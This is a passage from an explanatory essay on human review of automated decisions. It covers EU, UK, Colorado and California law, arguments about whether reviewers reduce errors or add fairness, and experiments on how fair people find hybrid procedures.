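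Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

The incidents behind the fine date from 2018 to 2022, before the appeal court ruled, so Uber isn't being punished for ignoring that court. In 2023 individual drivers had to go to court over their own accounts, whereas in 2026 a regulator penalised the practice as a whole. In neither case did liability depend on showing that a driver was innocent of fraud or that his ratings were undeserved, because a company can break Article 22 by how it makes a decision, even if the decision is correct.

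### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A lender can now automate its refusals without first finding an exception that applies, though tighter conditions remain for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

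Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it reads this in a draft published on 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
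- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply every time the organisation makes a decision about someone. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* adds that in recruitment, the review must cover every candidate, not just the high scorers. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, since designers finish their work long before the bank decides about this applicant. A designer could still be responsible for the decision under the philosophers' tracing condition, but the ICO wouldn't count that designer as involved in it.

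A fixed rule may fall outside these provisions. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, a person has made the decision and the software applies it. The bank's cut-off of 60 looks like such a rule, but the applicant's score of 54 is an evaluation of her, so the refusal counts as an automated decision. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how much the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict things about someone. The ICO says profiling is often so complex that a reviewer can't fully explain or challenge the result.

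The ICO's draft and the Dutch guidance differ over what the reviewer should look at. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the system's data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though the data alone wouldn't show the manager a reason for lateness such as a dentist's appointment. The Dutch authority expects a reviewer to be able to consider information beyond what the algorithm used. The ICO's list isn't exhaustive, so the ICO may expect the same in some cases, but its example sets an easier standard.

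The ICO's criteria are not settled. The consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the final version was still pending in June. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected before the end of the year. In its rules for law enforcement, the *Data Protection Act 2018* also lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, that a given arrangement does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Article 22D contains a similar power for everyone else.

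### What a bank gains by claiming meaningful review

If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person affected information about that decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The organisation must act on a request within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

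In the earlier lending example, the bank refused 620 of 2,000 applicants, 140 of whom would have repaid. If software alone had refused them, the bank would owe all 620 an explanation specific to their case and, on request, reconsideration by a person. It would owe them neither if an employee had taken a meaningful part in each refusal, though equality law and the rest of data protection law would still apply.

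The bank is also the first to judge whether its employee's part was meaningful, and the applicant sees only the letter. If the bank classifies a nominal reviewer as a real one, the applicant gets neither a proper review before the refusal nor the right to demand one afterwards. Ben Wagner warned in 2019 that rules written for purely automated decisions wouldn't apply where people merely rubber-stamp the results. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes this warning in a discussion of workplace software. Regulators have since made clear that rubber-stamping doesn't take a decision outside the rules, but the bank still benefits from its own classification until somebody discovers the rubber-stamping.

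Even a conscientious reviewer can't fully replace the safeguards. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the bank is deciding, from human intervention, which the applicant requests afterwards. Someone who intervenes must consider any new evidence the applicant supplies, whereas the employee who read her file before the refusal may never have heard from her. Frequent changes to results after these later reviews may point to a fault in the system, so the ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often they happen, though a bank outside the provisions has no duty to do so.

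A lender's motive to falsely claim human review depends on what else the law allows. In the EU, a lender that can't use one of the exceptions can't lawfully make the decision without meaningful human involvement. In the UK, it can usually automate the decision if it provides the safeguards, so a false claim mainly saves it the expense of providing them. The British reform therefore weakened one motive for false claims, but it also removed the general prohibition on fully automated decisions that had protected applicants.

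Similarly, police forces needn't provide the four safeguards under the *Data Protection Act 2018* when that is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect can't see this review and may not know that any of this has happened, so their protection depends entirely on the review's quality.

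### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's governor signed a new law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The law applies when a system's output materially influences a consequential decision about a person. This test depends on how much the software contributed, whereas a European lender can ask whether its employee contributed enough. Colorado's law therefore covers many procedures that combine software and human judgment, and makes it harder to benefit from an untested claim of human involvement.

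The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central one. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation using it reviews that output before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

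- They independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority and the subject-matter expertise for their own review.
- The organisation made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list.

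CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had asked for a much looser rule. It objected that the law would cover any output that was more than a trivial factor in a decision, and it wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human keeps full authority to decide. The August draft of the rules offered two standards, which differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. According to Byte Back (2026), current workflows would satisfy the second more easily. The adopted rule still starts from the assumption that a score someone has seen has influenced them.

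If the law covers the tool, the employer has 30 days to send a rejected candidate a disclosure explaining the tool's role, and 15 days to respond if she asks for more information. If she requests a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. These duties don't apply if the employer rebuts the presumption. Employers in Colorado therefore still have an incentive to claim real review, but they need records to support the claim.

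Records showing that a person decided independently of a tool's score don't show that the decision was fair. A recruiter who rejects highly ranked candidates out of prejudice creates strong evidence that the score didn't control the decision. Staney points out that the presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules weren't final in early December 2026. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI also blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Once enforcement starts, only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation.

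### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the CCIA notes approvingly. The decisions of the hiring manager who interviewed every candidate would probably fall outside those rules without the manager having to rebut anything.

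Its new employment law, SB 947, gives the reviewer a different role. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles describes its main provisions, drawing on several law firms' analyses. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work product or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

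Under SB 947, an employer still has other duties after a human corroborates an automated system's output. It must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and she can ask for a description of the data the system used. But she doesn't learn about the system in advance and can't sue under the law, and penalties are capped at $500 per violation. The corroboration duty also applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software, so an employer can avoid it by maintaining that it didn't.

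Corroborating a decision is a narrower task than making it afresh. A supervisor who has to corroborate a finding that a worker is too slow may use records from the same monitoring system, without asking whether the target was reasonable. The rule's value will depend on how independent the supporting information is.

The table compares how these laws treat two reviewers. One clicks "confirm" without looking. The other has the necessary time and authority, examines evidence beyond the software's output, and then agrees with that output.

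| Law | The reviewer clicks "confirm" | The reviewer examines other evidence and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated and needs an exception | Article 22 normally doesn't apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision is solely automated and the safeguards apply | The safeguards don't apply |
| Colorado's rules | The presumption stands and the law covers the tool | The employer can probably rebut the presumption |
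| California's SB 947, if the employer relies primarily on the system | The employer may not act on the output | The employer may act on it but must notify the worker |

Both reviewers reach the same result in this case, but only the second could have reached a different one. For the right-hand column to apply, an organisation has to be able to prove that its reviewer is like the second.

### The duty to provide oversight

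The EU's AI Act applies to the system as well as to individual decisions. Its high-risk category includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

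According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), under Article 14 these people should know the system's limitations, be aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop an output. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is broader than protecting an individual applicant from a bad refusal.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so banks may have to comply later than the original date.

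A bank could meet this duty and still make solely automated decisions. Suppose one well-trained employee watches the lending software all day, understands its weaknesses and can halt it if refusals suddenly double. That may be good oversight of the system, but if nobody looks at an applicant's file before the software refuses her loan, the refusal is solely automated under the GDPR. A bank could also have an employee review every file carefully enough to satisfy Article 22 while nobody monitors the software for errors that are visible only across thousands of files.

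The EDPS sets a more demanding standard in its guidance to EU institutions. It calls oversight "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By this definition, a reviewer who has time, training and authority but doesn't improve the bank's decisions isn't providing meaningful oversight. The same reviewer would probably meet the ICO's draft criteria, which concern what a reviewer does and is able to do. The criteria don't require the bank to compare its decisions with and without the reviewer.

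### The view of the UK's human rights committee

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

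That kind of independence is hard for an employee who sees "54, decline" before opening the file. The Colorado rules presume that seeing the score first influences him, whereas the ICO's draft doesn't make this a separate test. A bank that took the committee seriously might have the employee record a view before seeing the score, though he would then read the file without any help the score might have given.

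The committee doesn't think better reviewers would be enough. It found that people often don't know AI is being used in a way that affects them, which makes it hard for them to use a right to challenge a decision. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even when those organisations are poorly placed to spot the risks. It wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible, and called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government missed its deadline for responding and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

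## The argument that human review keeps decisions fair without losing AI's benefits

The laws just described treat a human reviewer as a safeguard, and some plans for using AI rely heavily on one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) recounts how Nevada's employment agency planned to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits to cut the process "from three hours to five minutes". The tool processes the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs or revises it.

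If this works, claimants get their rulings sooner and a person still checks every one. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the hope behind such arrangements as getting "the best of both worlds". For the bank, the argument goes like this:

1. Software decides faster, more consistently and more accurately than the bank's staff.
2. It still makes mistakes, and it misses unusual circumstances that nobody recorded.
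3. A reviewer can tell which outputs are mistaken or don't fit the applicant.
4. The reviewer will change those outputs and leave the others alone.
5. So the bank keeps the advantages of software and gets rid of many of its mistakes.

Premises 1 and 3 can both be true because a less accurate reviewer can correct more accurate software if the reviewer has information the software lacks. An employee who would make more mistakes than the software over a thousand files can still notice that it has misread a payslip.

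Speed is harder to keep. If a referee needs an hour to check a transcript properly, the ruling takes over an hour, and if she takes five minutes, she is mostly trusting the AI's draft. AI can speed up the checking too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate than reviewers without one. The argument also depends on the person and the AI together doing better than the AI alone.

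### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human reviewer even if the software made fewer mistakes alone. One reason is individual justice, which Reuben Binns discusses in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Binns starts from two of Aristotle's maxims. The first is that like cases deserve like treatment, which suits software because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result. The second is that some matters, including human behaviour, cannot be judged correctly in general terms. On this view, the bank should assess the applicant on her own qualities and circumstances, not by generalising from past customers who resemble her.

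Binns points out that a model trained on past customers judges applicants by the features they share with others, even if it treats similar applicants similarly. A human reviewer can look into facts the model leaves out, such as why an applicant missed two payments, and can reason about mitigating circumstances. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms in courts conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

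People also generalise. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees with only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. It still gives a reason for letting judges override an algorithm, because faulty data or unusual facts can make the algorithm unreliable in a particular case. That reason supports occasional overrides, but Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that if reviewers tailor every decision, the organisation loses the fairness of treating like cases alike.

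Another reason for human review is dignity, and Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. On the strong version, letting software make an important decision about someone reduces her to her data, and a human decision-maker shows her respect simply by being human. On the weak version, the human decision-maker matters because of what he does, such as hearing her side or letting her contest the result. The weak version is easier to defend, because it's hard to see how an employee who clicks "confirm" without opening her file has shown her any respect. She might reasonably prefer software that let her explain her missed payments.

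The third reason for human review is to have someone who answers for the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) counts this accountability as a form of fairness, because liability compensates victims and deters carelessness, and software can't pay damages or be deterred by the threat of them. But an organisation can also use a reviewer as a "moral crumple zone", a term Crootof and colleagues borrow for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the people who chose it.

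Their example is the USS *John McCain*, a destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The US Navy charged him with homicide, although others were better placed to prevent another collision. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

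### Which reviewer for which reason

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the bank.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Who would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | An experienced lender with time and extra information |
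| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Someone on duty who can halt all refusals |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Someone who understands how the software reached 54 |
| Dignitary | Show the applicant respect | Someone who talks to her |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | A manager with power over the system |
| Stand-in | Show that the bank has done something about the risk | Anyone with a suitable title |
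| Friction | Slow the process down | Anyone who has to approve each case |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Any current employee |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Someone who helps applicants use it |

One person can fill several of these roles, but being good at one doesn't make them good at the others. A back-office lender might catch the most errors but never speak to an applicant. A branch employee might listen patiently as an applicant explains her divorce but have no power to change the result. The friction role also works against the argument's first premise, because its purpose is to slow decisions somewhat.

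The roles also call for different evidence. Proof that reviewers don't reduce errors would defeat the case for a corrective reviewer, but not the case for someone who hears applicants out. If a bank hired the employee to catch errors and he catches none, it can't defend his role on grounds of dignity unless he actually deals with applicants. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are stand-ins.

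### When review reduces errors

Suppose that every decision is either right or wrong, so that changing a wrong one makes it right. Three numbers then determine what a corrective reviewer achieves:

- *e* is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that he wrongly changes.

After the review, the remaining errors are the ones he missed plus the ones he introduced:

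final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is lower than *e*. That requires *eh* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or, dividing both sides by *ef*:

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 files contain 100 errors and 900 correct decisions. A reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions adds 45 errors, so he has to fix more than 45 of the original 100 to lower the error rate. If he fixes exactly 45, he overrides 90 decisions without changing the error rate, which is one way override rates can be misleading.

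Now suppose the software is wrong only 2% of the time. It makes 20 errors and 980 correct decisions, and the same reviewer wrongly changes 49 of the correct ones. Even if he catches all 20 errors, the bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions instead of the 20 the software would have made alone. No reviewer can help here unless he wrongly changes less than about 2% of the correct outputs. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" on everything has an *h* and an *f* of zero, which leaves the bank with 20 wrong decisions, fewer than with the diligent reviewer.

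Human review can improve bad software much more easily. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, and 44% when a person reviewed them. With an error rate *e* of 93%, a reviewer who caught 8% of the errors would help even if he also reversed every correct finding. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so they don't show how many errors the reviewers caught. Review may have helped a lot, but a process that is wrong about 44% of the people it accuses of fraud needs other changes too.

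The formula treats *h* as constant, but it may fall as the software improves, because the remaining errors can be the hardest to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that reviewers caught false matches under a range of settings, but their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the software makes the fewest false matches. Something similar could happen in lending if the bank fixes its payslip reader and leaves its staff with only the borderline cases.

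The formula also counts every error equally, but wrongly accusing someone of fraud may be far worse than wrongly paying a claim. If so, a reviewer who makes more mistakes in total may still be worth having if they prevent enough of the serious ones. An organisation that relies on this defence has to say how many wrongly paid claims it would accept to prevent one false accusation.

Human review can leave fewer errors if the reviewer sees only the files the software is least certain about. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes two thresholds instead of one. The software approves applicants above the upper threshold, refuses those below the lower one and sends everyone in between to a person. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 files, and 60 of them are in the 200 files it is least certain about. A reviewer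 who corrects 50% of the errors he sees and wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions would fix 30 errors and add 7 in those 200 files, leaving 77 overall. If he reviewed all 1,000 files at the same rates, he would fix 50 and add 45, leaving 95.

That comparison may overstate the method's advantage, since the uncertain files are probably also harder for the reviewer. The method also leaves 40 errors in files that nobody checked because the software was confident. The applicants wrongly refused in those files would have received solely automated decisions, so the bank may make fewer mistakes than if it reviewed every file, but have a weaker legal claim to human involvement.

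### Two groups with different error rates

A reviewer who lowers the average error rate can still make things worse for some applicants. For example, the software might be wrong for 5% of one group and 15% of another group of the same size, and the reviewer might wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs in each. The table shows the results if he catches half of the software's errors in both groups, and if he catches half in the first group but only 20% in the second.

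| | First group | Second group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 5% | 15% | 10% | 10 points |
| He catches 50% in both groups | 7.25% | 11.75% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| He catches 50% in the first, 20% in the second | 7.25% | 16.25% | 11.75% | 9 points |

If the reviewer is equally skilled with both groups, the gap in error rates shrinks by more than half and the average error rate falls slightly. But people in the first group now face more errors than they did before the bank hired him, because the software makes few mistakes there for him to catch and many correct decisions that he could wrongly overturn. He would have to catch more than 95% of the errors in that group to improve on the software. Someone who cares most about equality between groups may accept this, but a good applicant from the first group who is refused because of the review has an obvious reason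 to complain.

The bank could review only the second group, which would lower the average to about 8.4% without harming the first. But if the groups are ethnic, sorting files this way could itself be unlawful discrimination.

In the last row, review makes both groups worse off, yet the gap is still a point smaller than with software alone. A bank that reported only the gap could present this as progress. The assumption behind the row is plausible because a reviewer may know less about the second group's jobs and documents. If the model was trained on past decisions by the reviewer and his colleagues, he may also share its biases and find its mistakes convincing.

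### Green's objection

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all these policies share two flaws.

The first is that they take premises 3 and 4 of the argument above for granted, and so assume abilities people mostly lack. Green reads the research as showing that people often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and that training and explanations don't reliably fix this. The psychologist Bainbridge described a structural difficulty in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is right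 can be harder than making one.

The second flaw Green identifies is that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was at fault, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give him that technology. Green notes that Austria's public employment service similarly praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics point to its limitations.

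Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. This objection is strong against the court's reasoning about Loomis but weaker against discretion in general, because a judge can let a score tip a close case without letting it decide every case.

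The same goes for Green's advice to fix or abandon any algorithm that needs frequent overrides. The advice is right when the algorithm has a known fault, such as misreading parental leave. It doesn't help with the circumstances individual justice is about, which are too rare or varied for anyone to build into the software.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve both before the agency uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is unfit for the purpose, the agency shouldn't use it just because a person will review its output. Green also doesn't want to leave decisions to software alone.

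### How defenders reply

Corrêa and colleagues accept that reviewers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to question it. They still think oversight is preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. The arithmetic above counts against this as a general rule, because an extra check does harm if it spoils more good decisions than it corrects bad ones. Their argument from empathy is stronger. They imagine a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing, learns that the student looks after siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. What the teacher learns changes what would be fair, even though it doesn't reveal an error in the marks. To learn it, she needed time and permission to ask.

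Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's poor decisions don't justify handing the decisions to software, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that the usual comparison of human and machine performance leaves out. This is a reply to anyone who would use Green's evidence to remove the reviewer, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who sees a score and has forty seconds to decide will take those considerations into account.

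A third group focuses on the organisation rather than the reviewer. Crootof and colleagues criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person who does well what the software does badly and expect to get the strengths of both. But working with software changes the person's job, for instance from assessing applicants to staying alert while the software assesses them. Crootof and colleagues would rather regulate the combined system, as governments already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

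Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), which Crick cites for this shift towards institutions, models oversight on democracy. Citizens can trust a democratic government partly because it is designed around distrust of the people in office, with elections, courts and divided powers to guard against incompetent or corrupt officials. Laux wants organisations to design oversight with the same distrust of reviewers.

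At the bank, that could mean testing the employee on files where the right answer is known, and having several people decide the most contested cases. Staff whose bonuses don't depend on default rates could check his work, and applicants could appeal to someone outside his department. The bank might also replace its outside auditors every few years, so that they don't go easy on it to keep its business. Each measure has drawbacks. New auditors know less about the system, for example, and groups can amplify their members' mistakes as well as correct them.

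Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of Green's first point, since nobody would build such safeguards for a reviewer they expected to do well without them. But the reply is also a reason not to conclude that all review must fail just because unsupported reviewers have failed.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

An applicant might be entitled to a human reviewer even if reviewers make decisions worse on average. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right against the state: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each person, and harmful effects on society. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right. Huq also thinks that, because people choose a model's data and aims, a demand for a human decision is really about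 when in the process a person gets involved.

Insisting on human judgment can make decisions less accurate, as happened in Flint, Michigan. The city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes. The case is less useful for assessing the other arguments, because the choice of which pipe to dig up doesn't affect anyone's dignity.

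But Huq also retells a story from Cathy O'Neil that supports human review. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Instead of a right to human review, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the applicants it rates as 80% likely to repay do repay. Huq intends the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well. But a system can be well calibrated across thousands of people and still be wrong about Taylor, who would need some way to get her record corrected. A human reviewer could provide that on appeal without reviewing everyone else's file.

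The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up Huq's suggestion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and expects that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. Shany (2023) instead examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights. They relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision could become established on that basis without the general justification Huq looked for, but its political support would then depend partly on whether people still believe human decisions are fairer.

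## Experiments that vary how much a human is involved

Researchers who want to know whether a reviewer makes a procedure seem fairer usually run a vignette experiment. They write several versions of a short description, called a vignette, of how an organisation reaches a decision, and vary how much a person does. For example, software refuses a loan on its own in one version, and an employee studies the file first in another. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and rates how fair the procedure is, often from 1 to 7. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and opinion of banks, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the description.

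Studies use different scales, so researchers often express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around the average. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small. At that size, a random person from the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

### People compared with software

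The simplest experiments compare a person deciding alone with software deciding alone, and their findings conflict. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which participants rated a human judge as fairer than an algorithmic one. It also describes a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students thought an algorithm would decide university admissions more fairly than a committee. In a third study, by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers. Whether people think software is fairer than a human therefore depends partly on which humans it would replace. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 collected their data in the United States, and criminal justice was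 the most common subject.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people the same assessments under different labels. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, a prediction of whether each would repay, and whether they did. Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the other half that a statistical model had. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all about applicants who did repay. Because both groups saw the same mistakes, the study ruled out the possibility that participants who prefer a human are simply guessing that software makes more of them.

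Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of the two were statistically indistinguishable until the first mistake and diverged afterwards.

Mok and colleagues also varied who was harmed by the mistakes. In one version the mistakes affected men and women equally, and in the other they affected only women. The first biased mistake lowered the model's ratings more than the analyst's, and by the end participants rated a biased analyst about as well as an unbiased model. Two participants who had watched the analyst wrongly reject every creditworthy woman still called the analyst fair in their comments. These finer comparisons rest on about 45 people per group, so the size of the differences is uncertain. But they suggest that a bank could make discriminatory refusals look more acceptable by attributing them to an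 employee.

People can also want software to decide and then like its decisions less. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) ran an online experiment with real money and volunteers from a University of Hamburg laboratory's pool. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, and a decision-maker then redistributed the tokens within pairs. Participants who could choose the decision-maker picked an algorithm over an uninvolved person in more than 63% of cases. The algorithm followed patterns in what 506 survey respondents had considered fair.

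Afterwards, participants rated how fair each decision was. Across all participants, Chugunova and Luhan found no detectable difference between the ratings of human and algorithmic decisions. Among participants who had experienced both, human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for what people won or lost. The algorithm treated each type of token separately, so 12% of its decisions followed no consistent principle, compared with 5% of the human ones. Inconsistency lowered a decision's rating by about 1.4 points, far more than the difference between human and algorithmic decisions.

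### Four procedures in three settings

Organisations that keep a reviewer are mostly choosing between kinds of hybrid, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested two of them. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read about three decisions: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration authority should send a refugee. For any one participant, the procedure was the same in all three:

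- Human alone: an official analyses the case in depth and decides.
- High involvement: software analyses the case, and the official always makes a separate in-depth analysis before deciding.
- Low involvement: the official usually decides on the software's analysis alone and only sometimes makes a separate one, but keeps the discretion to depart from it.
- Software alone: the software decides and the official can't override it.

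In the school scenario, an admissions board took the official's place. Participants never learned the outcome of any case, so they were judging only the procedure. The table shows their average fairness ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Procedure | Policing | School | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
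| Low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Software alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Across the three settings combined, high involvement scored reliably higher than every other procedure, and software alone scored reliably lower than the rest. The differences are modest, with the largest, between high involvement and software alone, at 0.56 points, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report the effect sizes as correlations, for which 0.1 counts as small. The correlation is 0.16 for high involvement against software alone, 0.12 against low involvement and 0.09 against a human alone. Even software alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

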